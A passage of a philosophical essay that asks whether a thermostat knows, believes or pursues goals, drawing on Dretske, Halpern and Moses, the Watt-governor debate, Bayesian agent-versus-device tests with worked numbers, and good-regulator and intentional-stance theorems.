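| the same, plus sensors stuck at a low reading | nothing |

A second sensor on the far wall can restore some of the lost knowledge. If a draught can reach either sensor but never both at once, neither switch alone knows that the room is cold. But when both switches are closed, at least one sensor is out of the draught, so the rest of the room must be below 20.5. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses call this distributed knowledge, which a group can have even if no member has it.

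McCarthy's criteria left open whether a thermostat's state concerns the room or only the air at the sensor. The definition helps answer this question. Under it, the switch in a draughty house can know only about the air at the sensor. But this answer depends on which situations we count as possible, and the definition does not specify how to choose them.

### Knowledge without thought

Halpern and Moses showed that knowledge of this kind obeys the laws of S5, a standard system of logic for necessity and knowledge:

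- Whatever the device knows is true, because the actual situation is one of those in which it is in its present state.
- If it knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, it knows *q*.
- It knows everything that is true in all possible situations.
- If it knows *p*, it knows that it knows *p*.
- If it does not know *p*, it knows that it does not.

The last two laws hold even for a thermostat, though they sound absurd for a device to which McCarthy ascribed no beliefs about its own beliefs. They hold because what a device knows depends only on its state, so it knows the same things in every situation where it is in that state, without any part of it having to examine another.

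The second and third laws mean that a closed switch knows every logical consequence of the air's being below 19.5°C, and every theorem of mathematics. This property, called logical omniscience, is a serious fault in a theory of what people know. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argued that it is harmless in a theory of simple machines that just respond to their surroundings. The observer who describes the machine may have to work through long proofs, but the machine only has to act, because it "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". The observer can also restrict the language to events relevant to the machine.

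Fagin and colleagues also described this notion of knowledge as external. A component cannot answer questions from what it knows in this sense, and the notion is meant for designers reasoning about the system. A web page on situated automata, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example in which a designer specifies that an input bit is on only when it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. A compiler then produces a small circuit with an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. All the reasoning about rain happens before anyone builds the circuit. Halpern and Moses used the same notion to explain why two generals cannot be sure of attacking together if they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy might capture.

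These are good reasons for engineers to use the definition, but they do not show that it captures what we ordinarily mean by knowledge. The definition sets no lower limit on how simple a knower can be. Halpern and Moses observed that even a processor that is always in the same state knows every fact that is true throughout the system. By the same reasoning, a stone knows these facts too, as does a thermostat whose switch has rusted in one position.

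### Dretske's theory of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske also based knowledge on correlation, but he denied that simple instruments know anything. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the theory from his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that something is *F* if

P(*F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first condition closely resembles the computer scientists' definition, with probability 1 in place of truth in every possible situation. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) develops a translation of Dretske's definition into modal logic. The second condition excludes the stone and the rusted switch, because something that is always in the same state cannot raise the probability of anything. It also excludes the theorems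 of mathematics, which have a probability of 1 already.

Dretske required the correlation to rest on a law or a stable regularity. The thermometer in his room carries the information that his room is at 72°F. It doesn't carry that information about your room, even if your room is also at 72°F, because it would give the same reading if your room were colder.

He gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. With a lower threshold, such as 0.9, a signal could carry the information that *A* and the information that *B* without carrying the information that both are true. Information could also be lost along a chain. If a sensor is right about the air 91 per cent of the time and an indicator light is right about the sensor 91 per cent of the time, the light may be right about the air only 83 per cent of the time, although each link meets the 0.9 threshold. Finally, if we draw a ball from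 a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know that it is red before we look.

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science, made this requirement his central objection to the theory in *Probability and information*, though he did not think the mistake was fatal to the general plan. The obvious worry is that no instrument is perfect. Dretske replied that we calculate the probabilities while holding certain conditions fixed, such as the stiffness of a meter's spring. He called these "channel conditions" and compared them to the standard by which we call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and dust.

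The comparison is fair, but the problem of the draught remains. Whether a closed switch carries information about the room depends on whether we treat still air as a channel condition. Dretske admitted that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in such choices, and thought our ordinary concept of knowledge has it too. A thermostat's information therefore depends on us more than his description of information as an "objective commodity" suggests. Once we have fixed the conditions, however, the information the switch carries does not depend on anyone's opinion.

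### Sensors, switches and beliefs

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. The feature of the signal that carries the information must be what produces the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. If any knock at all would have convinced you that your friend had arrived, your belief is not knowledge, because the pattern played no part in causing it. A thermostat meets this causal condition, because the bend in its metal strip both carries the information about the air temperature and closes the switch. The account also requires a belief, and it is a further question whether the closed switch is one.

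Dretske's distinction between two ways of coding information gives partial support to the idea that a thermostat can know something. A signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analogue form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup conveys the same fact in analogue form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

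Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, described a device that tells a novice driver which gear to use by sounding one of four tones according to the car's speed. The speedometer distinguishes 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and if they are equally likely, each reading carries about 6.6 bits of information. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, so it narrows 100 possibilities to 25 and carries only 2 bits. The device puts 32 and 43 miles per hour in one class by discarding the difference between them. Dretske thought that a system does nothing like recognition or classification until it discards information in this way.

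A thermostat works like Dretske's tone device, with a sensor instead of a speedometer and a switch instead of tones. The switch responds in the same way to 12 and 17 degrees. A plain thermometer doesn't group temperatures like this; it only passes on what it registers. Dretske called the tone device's response a primitive form of generalisation, but he did not count the device as a genuine perceiver or knower because it cannot learn. A child who learns to recognise daffodils receives no more information from them than before, but changes what she extracts from it. The tone device cannot start responding to speeds between 30 and 35, even though the speedometer registers them.

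Learning clearly distinguishes a child from a thermostat, but it is less clear that belief requires learning. A person who lost the ability to learn would still have beliefs. Dretske could answer that this person had learned in the past or was born with suitable concepts, since he allowed that some concepts might be innate. A thermostat's threshold is also in place before it is used, although a factory set it.

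Dretske had two further reasons for denying that carrying information is enough for belief. The first is that beliefs can be false, whereas a state cannot carry the information that the air is cold unless the air is cold. He explained error by the job that a state acquires in learning, an idea he developed in later work. The second is that a switch that carries information about the air's temperature also carries information about the average energy of its molecules, because a law of physics links the two. A person, however, can believe that the air is cold without believing anything about molecules. Dretske therefore held that thermometers and voltmeters have only "traces of mentality" and, because they have no beliefs, no knowledge. His reasons apply equally to the simple thermostat.

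### Tree rings and puddles

Correlations are common in nature, and most have nothing to do with minds. The width of a tree's rings correlates with the weather in the years when they grew. If narrow rings come from drought in every situation we count as possible, then on this account a stump with narrow rings knows that there was a drought. A puddle with ice on it knows that the temperature was recently at or below freezing. Even a metal strip taken out of a thermostat and left in a drawer knows roughly how warm the drawer is.

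The definition implies that a puddle can know things, which is a serious problem if it is offered as an account of knowledge, but not if it is used as a design tool. Dretske avoids the problem by requiring belief, so the puddle has information but no knowledge. Anyone who wants to credit the thermostat with knowledge but not the puddle has to find a difference between them. The natural candidate is use, since the bend in the thermostat's strip controls the furnace, while the ice does nothing for the puddle.

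### Watt's governor

Philosophers have tested this idea on an older control device, James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turned an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle turned faster, the arms swung up, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. As the spindle slowed, the arms dropped and the valve opened. The arms' angle therefore varies with the engine's speed and controls it, much as a thermostat's sensor varies with air temperature and controls the furnace.

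In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms nonetheless does not represent the speed of the flywheel. Bechtel answered him in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). Both took a representation to be something that stands in for another thing, so that a system can act appropriately towards that thing. Bechtel added that a representation must have a user. Here the user is the valve mechanism, which sets the flow of steam using the information that the arms' angle carries about the flywheel.

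Van Gelder's first argument was that engineers explain Watt's governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that their explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could. This shows why the arms are there, but an explanation in terms of forces and linkages seems to lose nothing if it doesn't say that the arms stand in for the speed.

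Van Gelder also argued that correlation alone is not representation, and Bechtel accepted this. Van Gelder's further objection was that the arms' angle does not correlate properly with the speed, because it lags behind except when the engine is running steadily. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late and partly wrong. The definition of knowledge in terms of possible situations gives a more exact answer, because a lag reduces what a state knows but does not eliminate it. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads within 0.5°C of what the air temperature was two minutes ago, and the air never changes by more than 0.2°C a minute. When the reading is below 19°C, the air is now below 19.9°C. Without the lag, it would be below 19.5°C.

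Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing could not stand in for another that it also affects, and he seems right about this. A speedometer still shows a car's speed when the driver uses the reading to adjust that speed.

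Van Gelder contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, in sequence. An electronic thermostat works rather like the computational governor, while one with a metal strip is more like Watt's device. If van Gelder was right that the difference matters, two thermostats that keep a room at the same temperature could differ in whether they represent that temperature. McCarthy, who ascribed the same beliefs to both, would have found that odd. Tonneau, reviewing a later book on the subject, suggested that van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation.

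### Firing pins

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) opens with Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that had supposedly held the stars in place as they turned, although the stars no longer moved in his system. Ramsey suspected that some talk of representation in cognitive science had outlived its purpose in the same way. As Ward (2026) explains, Ramsey thought representation depends on what a state does in a system, so he asked what makes a state function as a representation at all. He called this the job description challenge.

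Ramsey devoted a chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, to states that count as representations because something outside the system reliably causes them. *Representation Re-construed* reports his objection that this notion includes far too much. Smoke would represent fire, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen, and the firing pin of a gun would represent whether someone had pulled the trigger.

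If a representation must have a user, the smoke and the rust don't qualify, but the firing pin may still do so. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, the cartridge responds to the pin, and the gunsmith put the pin there for this purpose. Bechtel cited the same features in the governor's arms. He could accept that the pin represents the trigger, but then "represents" means little more than "passes on an effect by design", and it means little to say that a thermostat represents something. *Representation Re-construed* agrees with Ramsey that the pin represents nothing, but doubts that his description of the receptor notion captures how cognitive scientists use it.

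Ward proposes a stricter standard, under which a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The closed switch of a simple thermostat fails this standard because it only runs the furnace. Dennett's enriched thermostat has a better claim to having a representation, because it can respond to cold in several ways.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, discusses another standard, which Ramsey endorsed: a state represents by serving as an internal model of something outside the system. Suppose a heating controller stores a record of how quickly the house warms up in different weather, and uses it to work out that the furnace must start at 5.40 for the bedroom to reach 20 degrees by 7. The record stands in for the house while the house is still cold. If someone replaces the windows, the controller will start the furnace at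 the wrong time until the record changes. A simple thermostat has no such record and starts the furnace only when the air at its sensor is already cold.

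## Calculating whether a system is better described by goals or by mechanism

On Dennett's account of belief as a predictable pattern, whether a thermostat has beliefs depends on whether goals and beliefs predict its switching better, for the effort involved, than its mechanism does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate an answer, using a record of a system's inputs and actions to compute the probability that the system is an agent.

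### Rules against goals

Orseau and colleagues describe the same record of a system's behavior in two ways. As a device, the system follows a rule that links each situation to an output. As an agent, it picks whatever output best serves a goal, apart from occasional errors. Neither description refers to the system's internal workings.

On the device side, the rule depends on a context, such as what the system has just sensed. In each context, the system takes each of its *A* possible actions with some fixed but unknown probability. Orseau and colleagues treat every set of probabilities as equally likely beforehand and average over all of them. If context *c* has come up *T*<sub>c</sub> times and the system took action *i* on *T*<sub>c,i</sub> of them, the probability of the whole record is

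*M*<sub>d</sub> = ∏<sub>c</sub> [(*A* − 1)! ∏<sub>i</sub> *T*<sub>c,i</sub>!] / (*T*<sub>c</sub> + *A* − 1)!

This number is high when the system does the same thing every time a context recurs, and falls as the number of contexts grows.

On the agent side, there is a list of possible goals. For each goal *u*, one works out the best action at every step. The agent takes it with probability 1 − ε and errs with probability ε, and since nobody knows ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If each step has exactly one best action, and the system took it on *T*⁺ of *T* steps, the record's probability given that goal is

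π<sub>u</sub> = 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *T*⁺) × (*A* − 1)<sup>*T* − *T*⁺</sup>]

where C(*T*, *T*⁺) is the number of ways to choose *T*⁺ steps out of *T*. Each goal has a weight *w*<sub>u</sub>, the weights add up to 1, and the agent side as a whole gives the record the probability *M*<sub>g</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>u</sub>π<sub>u</sub>.

Bayes' rule then combines the two sides. Starting from even odds,

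P(agent) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The device rules depended on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and on its last move, which gives 24 contexts and about 280 trillion error-free rules.

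They reported each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the observed path. A lower value is better, and a gap of one unit makes the better description about 2.7 times as probable. The last column below gives the gaps as odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for device |
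| heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 100 billion to 1 for device |
| moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

Most of these results agree with what an onlooker would say. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is still better evidence of a goal than the straight route, because the balloon was hard to reach and a longer path gives more evidence. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the triangle's path so simply that a goal adds nothing, though a person watching it follow the walls might say that it wanted to avoid them.

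For the random path, both descriptions do worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would score 138.6 over 100 steps. The method still gives "device" a probability of 0.92 because it considers only devices and agents. A high probability for one may simply mean that the other fits worse.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description scored 64.49. The agent description scored 92.14 when Orseau and colleagues required the goal to stay the same, but 30.30 when they allowed it to change occasionally. The same path is therefore strong evidence for a device if an agent's goal must stay fixed, but for an agent if the goal can change.

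All this work used very small grids. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions this limitation, then tries a related method in more complex settings.

### The thermostat's odds

Orseau and colleagues discussed the thermostat only informally. They placed it "on the knife edge", because "start heating if it is below the set temperature" and "keep it close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is clearly a device, since wanting to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. Although it only reacts to the board, "it wants to win at go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe its mechanism.

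They did no calculation for the thermostat, but a small example can be worked by hand with their formulas. The thermostat in this example has one threshold, two readings (cold and hot) and two switch positions. It always heats on a cold reading and never on a hot one, and half of the readings are cold. The reading is the only context. The agent side has three equally weighted goals: to keep the room near the set point, to make it as hot as possible and to make it as cold as possible.

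After ten readings, each context has come up five times, and the thermostat has always taken the same action in a given context. The device formula gives 1/6 for each context, so *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/36, or 0.0278. For the first goal, the thermostat took the best action all ten times, which gives 1/11. For each of the other goals, it did so five times out of ten, which gives 1/(11 × 252), or 0.0004. The average of the three is 0.0305, and the probability of "agent" is 0.0305/(0.0305 + 0.0278), or about 0.52.

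The probability of the agent description is about 0.90 after 100 readings and about 0.99 after 1,000. Both descriptions fit perfectly throughout, so the increase comes from how many unknown error rates they contain rather than from growing evidence that the thermostat has a goal. The device formula has a separate error rate for each possible reading, while the agent formula has one for all of them, so the device formula needs more data to settle on the same prediction.

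Suppose the device side instead consists of four fixed rules that share one error rate, just as the goals do: heat when it is cold, heat when it is hot, always heat, and never heat. The probability of "agent" is then about 0.40, however long the record. It falls below a half because two of the four rules fit perfectly. A device that follows "heat when it is hot" but errs every time behaves exactly like a thermostat. If we rule out error rates above a half on both sides, the probability rises to 0.57. If we keep the full range of error rates and add a fourth goal, to keep the room as far from the set point as possible, every goal matches one rule and the probability is exactly 0.50.

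| Device side | Agent side | After 10 readings | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate error rate for each reading | three goals | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| four rules, one error rate | three goals | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| the same, with error rates up to a half | three goals, with error rates up to a half | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| four rules, one error rate | four goals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The starting odds also matter. An observer who starts with a one in ten probability that the system is an agent ends at 0.49 in the case where even odds led to 0.90. A system with two readings and two actions has only four possible error-free rules, so describing it by goals hardly shortens the description. The result therefore depends almost entirely on what the observer assumed beforehand, rather than on facts about the thermostat.

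A thermostat with a temperature band gives a much more decisive result, which at first favours the device description instead. In Henzinger's model room, a thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 degrees does what is best for staying near 20 only about half the time. A device rule based on the reading and the last switch position predicts its switching perfectly. Over 100 readings spread through the heating cycle, the device description is more than a billion billion times as probable as the three goals together. But if we add a fourth goal, to stay near 20 with little switching, and tune it to produce this band, the probability of "agent" rises above 0.99. An observer who had to spread the weight over many possible tunings, most of them wrong, would get a lower probability.

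### Paying for complicated goals

To stop people from choosing rules and goals to suit themselves, we can consider every rule and goal that a computer program could express and give shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues discussed the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's standard scheme, which gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Unlike McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions, this scheme compares goals and mechanisms on one scale.

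"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" points out a drawback of its own method for comparing agent and device descriptions. A device program can contain an interpreter that takes any goal and works out the best action. Any agent description can therefore be turned into a device description that is longer by at most the fixed length of the interpreter, so evidence can never favour the agent description by more than that amount.

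They considered a different weighting that also counts how long a program runs, so that a device is penalized for all the planning the interpreter does. This creates the opposite problem, because if the agent side isn't penalized for planning and any device can be redescribed as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested weighting a goal of ℓ bits by 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>, which would give a ten-bit goal a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The correction is reasonable, but they offered it as an example, and a slightly different penalty could change the result in a case as close as the thermostat's.

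### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goals with pure chance instead of with a mechanism. In its main example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves one way or the other. The paper models the most random behaviour compatible with each level of success at getting the cheese, then measures how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse than a coin toss would. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

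A one-threshold thermostat has the same structure, with cold and hot in place of left and right. It scores 0.69 for the goal of staying near the set point, as high as the perfect mouse. The maximum score grows with the number of actions and decisions, so a chess program could score far higher. The measure shows one way in which the thermostat is a minimal case, but it does not account for the three-line rule that predicts the switch equally well.

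MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Dennett's lectern therefore scores zero, and so does a thermostat after someone cuts the wires to its furnace. One drawback is that a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

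In reply, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score measures an objective property. If the grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. The mouse then scores zero, which is also the highest possible score, so the score does not distinguish a mouse without the goal from one that has no chance to show it. The same problem arises for the thermostat with cut wires.

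Rajcic and Søgaard's other main worry is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The thermostat's goal could be a warm room, a warm sensor or a comfortable family. These goals all call for the same switching as long as the sensor and the family are in the same air, so records of ordinary days can't show which one the thermostat has. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, though the fit is an objective fact, as Dennett held about the success of his stance.

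### An interpretation for everything

The thermostat calculation used three or four goals. If there is no limit on the goals we may invent, any behaviour will fit some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

They describe a system purely by its behaviour, which is the probability of each output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. To interpret the system, an observer imagines an environment that supplies its inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot detect. This environment represents what the system believes about the world and what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of producing at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

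It follows that every system has a permissible interpretation. In an environment where success never happens, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom", nothing the system does can improve its chances, so whatever it does is optimal, as in the grid without cheese.

One might hope to exclude such cases by requiring the imagined environment to pick out the system's behaviour as the *only* optimal one. The second result shows which systems pass, and they are exactly the deterministic ones, whose outputs involve no chance. The proof constructs a suitable environment for each of them:

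- At every step, the environment signals success with probability 3/4, whatever has just happened.
- As long as the system does exactly what it would in fact do, this continues.
- The first time it does anything else, the environment turns into doom for good.

A system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. One that might deviate could do so before its first success, so it has some chance of failing. A system that behaves randomly, however, is a mixture of other possible behaviours. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them has a chance at least as high, and the random behaviour cannot be the only optimal one.

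This interpretation gives a thermostat the strange belief that it must close its switch at 19 degrees and open it at 21, and that if it ever does otherwise, it can no longer reach its goal. A thermostat whose switch has rusted open is equally convinced that it must never close it, and a clock that it must keep moving its hands. McGregor and colleagues described the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Apart from being deterministic, agents' behaviour has no special feature that a test like that of Orseau and colleagues could detect.

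This does not refute the Bayesian test. The doom-threatening environment has to contain a copy of the system's whole rule, so describing it takes about as long as describing the mechanism. If the test gives longer goals lower weights, goals of this kind have no advantage over the rules they copy. But the theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate agents from other deterministic systems. Any formal test that separates them does so through its weights, its list of goals or some other restriction.

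McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework shows which beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but not which attributions are better or more natural. They thought it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspected that the way to compare attributions lies in bounded rationality, which means judging a system only against others with similarly limited resources.

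Such limits change the results. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. His only optimal policy is a random one, tossing a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

Memory limits also affect how the attributed beliefs change over time. For systems without such limits, McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can always update the beliefs by Bayes' rule as new inputs arrive, provided the update also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, since its actions matter only in that case. Among systems with a fixed small number of internal states, the best one may not allow any such update. This matters for a thermostat, which has one bit of memory.

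### Good regulators

An older argument starts from the thermostat's success at its job, which has played no special part so far. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in a strong sense, any working thermostat would have to be a model of the system it regulates.

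They proved something weaker. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that, among the simplest regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, there is at least one whose action is a fixed function of the state of the system it regulates. For the one-threshold thermostat, this function maps cold to on and hot to off. It is a model only in the sense that the thermostat's states correspond to the room's. A thermostat with a band lacks even that correspondence with temperature, since at 20 degrees its switch can be in either position. Predictability is also an odd standard of success, because holding a room at exactly 40 degrees would meet it perfectly.

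The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a stronger result but requires more of the regulator. To cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that keeps a running total of past errors can cancel a steady heat leak. The principle does not apply to an on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature move up and down within a band. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects the principle to systems that update beliefs.

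Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, dropped the extra assumptions and obtained a theorem that covers every regulator. An observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as acceptable. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. The observer then reads the regulator's beliefs off the regulating set. In a given internal state, the regulator believes that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that internal state. The observer reads what the regulator wants off the good set in the same way.

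Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set is every state in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. To see what the theorem attributes to it, suppose that the thermostat switches on at 20 or below and off at 24 or above. The room warms by half a degree a minute with the furnace on and cools by half a degree a minute with it off. Because the temperature can run slightly past each threshold before the switch responds, the regulating set comes out as follows:

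| Switch | Temperatures in the regulating set | Belief attributed |
|---|---|---|
| on | above 19.5 and below 24 | The room is between 19.5 and 24. |
| off | above 20 and below 24.5 | The room is between 20 and 24.5. |

The beliefs update as the theorem requires. With the switch on, the thermostat believes that the room is between 19.5 and 24. After a minute of heating, this becomes 20 to 24.5. If the sensor then registers 24 or more, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is between 24 and 24.5. The switch goes off, and the belief attributed to the thermostat becomes the much wider range of 20 to 24.5. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget information it doesn't need, as long as it never rules out something that could be true.

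The two beliefs are nearly the same, and both amount to "all is well", because the definitions place the regulating set inside the good set. A thermostat that regulates successfully *never* believes that the room is too cold or too hot by the observer's standard. This is almost the reverse of what McCarthy ascribed to it, although his three-belief thermostat also spent nearly all its time believing that the room was OK.

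What we can attribute to the thermostat depends on the observer's choices. If the good set runs from 21 to 23 degrees, the same thermostat is not a good regulator, because the temperature always drifts out of that range, and we cannot use the theorem to attribute anything to it. If the good set runs from 19 to 25, an observer who knows that the room started at exactly 20 can choose a smaller regulating set and obtain more precise beliefs. The definition is symmetrical enough that we could even treat the room as an agent that regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accepted this because they regard the attribution as a stance that an observer takes towards a system, but they added that the patterns that make it possible are real.

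Virgo and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem may mean little in a particular case. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door under the theorem. It has only one internal state, so its belief that the door is where it should be never changes. A brick would likewise be a good regulator of a cellar that naturally stays between 19 and 25 degrees all year. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs about a case change with each discovery. Virgo and colleagues called the doorstop's model trivial and thought that many systems lie between these extremes, but they had no measure of how trivial a model is. The thermostat is much nearer to the doorstop, since it has only two beliefs and they overlap from 20 to 24 degrees.

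### Looking inside the machine

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a stricter test. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent acts on a world whose state it cannot observe directly, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. Under this test, an interpretation must account for the machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. Each internal state stands for a set of probabilities about the hidden state of the world. When an input arrives, the machine must move to an internal state that stands for exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes, and its output must always be the best action given those probabilities.

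One example is based on a problem solved by the engineer Edward Sondik. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action if *m* is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. If *m* starts at 0.5, an input of the first kind raises it to 0.648. An input of the second kind lowers it to 0.12, just above the threshold, and another input of that kind lowers it to 0.105, which changes the action.

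Like a thermostat, this machine has a quantity that rises and falls and an output that changes at a threshold. But the one-threshold thermostat responds only to its latest reading, whereas *m* combines evidence from all the inputs so far, so the same input can change the action on one occasion and not on another.

The thermostat still passes Biehl and Virgo's test. We can interpret a closed switch as certainty that the room is cold and an open one as certainty that it is hot. In an imagined world where the room becomes cold or hot at random each minute, the sensor is always right, and heating a cold room or leaving a hot one alone earns a reward, the switch follows Bayes' rule and always takes the best action. Unlike in a real house, the furnace in this world has no effect on the temperature, but the test requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another and with the actions, not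 that they be correct.

The test also doesn't determine how confident the thermostat is that the room is cold. If we assume its sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, a closed switch represents 90 per cent confidence, and every requirement still holds. The same is true for any figure above 50 per cent.

Every deterministic machine with a finite number of internal states passes, even a rusted switch. For any such machine, we can imagine a hidden variable that changes exactly as the machine's state does, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in that state. This is related to the doom construction. Some machines that change state at random fail. If the same reading could leave a switch either open or closed, both positions would have to stand for the same belief, but this framework allows only one action for each belief.

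This trivial construction is slightly more plausible for the thermostat with a band, because its hidden variable would copy a switch whose position depends on the room's recent history, unlike that of the rusted switch. Consistency alone does not distinguish the two cases, so whatever makes the thermostat's state a better candidate for belief must come from how that state is connected to the room.

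### Changing the wiring

One way to test that connection is to change the system's surroundings and see whether it still succeeds. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat moves the room toward its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

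Levine uses the example to introduce a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that do cope with such changes. The theorem concerns a system that learns which change someone has made to its surroundings and then does nearly as well as possible, across a large family of changes. If we know the system's goal, we can use its choices to work out an approximate model of what causes what in its surroundings. The closer its choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the model. Roughly, we vary the odds of two changes and note where the system switches from one action to another, because at that point it must treat the two actions as equally good.

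The theorem assumes that the system's actions do not affect the conditions that determine how good those actions are. This is false of any system that heats a room, because heating changes the room's temperature, although a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers goals that take several steps. Neither result shows whether or how the system stores the model internally. The first result also requires us to know the goal in advance. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the goal and the model, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

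Even so, testing a system under changed conditions distinguishes controllers that look identical in normal operation. Two thermostats might switch identically all winter and keep a house at 20 degrees. Suppose one has an input that signals when its output runs an air conditioner instead of a heater, and it reverses its rule when it receives that signal. Its behaviour then depends on what its switch does to the room. The other thermostat has no such input, so if it were connected to an air conditioner, it would keep cooling a cold room until somebody turned it off.

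## Whether a thermostat can be wrong

Wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner changes how its switch affects the room, while a candle like the one McCarthy's child held under the thermostat interferes with the sensor. Suppose the room is at 17°C, the furnace is running, and the switch opens at 21°C. The flame warms the air around the sensor to 25°C, so the switch opens, the furnace stops, and the room gets colder.

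Beliefs can be false, so a thermostat with beliefs should sometimes have a false one. A candle near the sensor in a cold room looks like an ideal case, because the thermostat seems to believe that the room is too hot. Nothing in the device has broken, so this would be misrepresentation, in which a state has false content, rather than a fault. But, as with the electric blanket's control on a radiator, a belief about the air at the sensor would still be true. If the thermostat's state is only ever about that air, a candle cannot make its content false.

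### What opens the switch

Several things besides a hot room can open the switch. Whether the thermostat is then wrong depends on what we take its state to be about:

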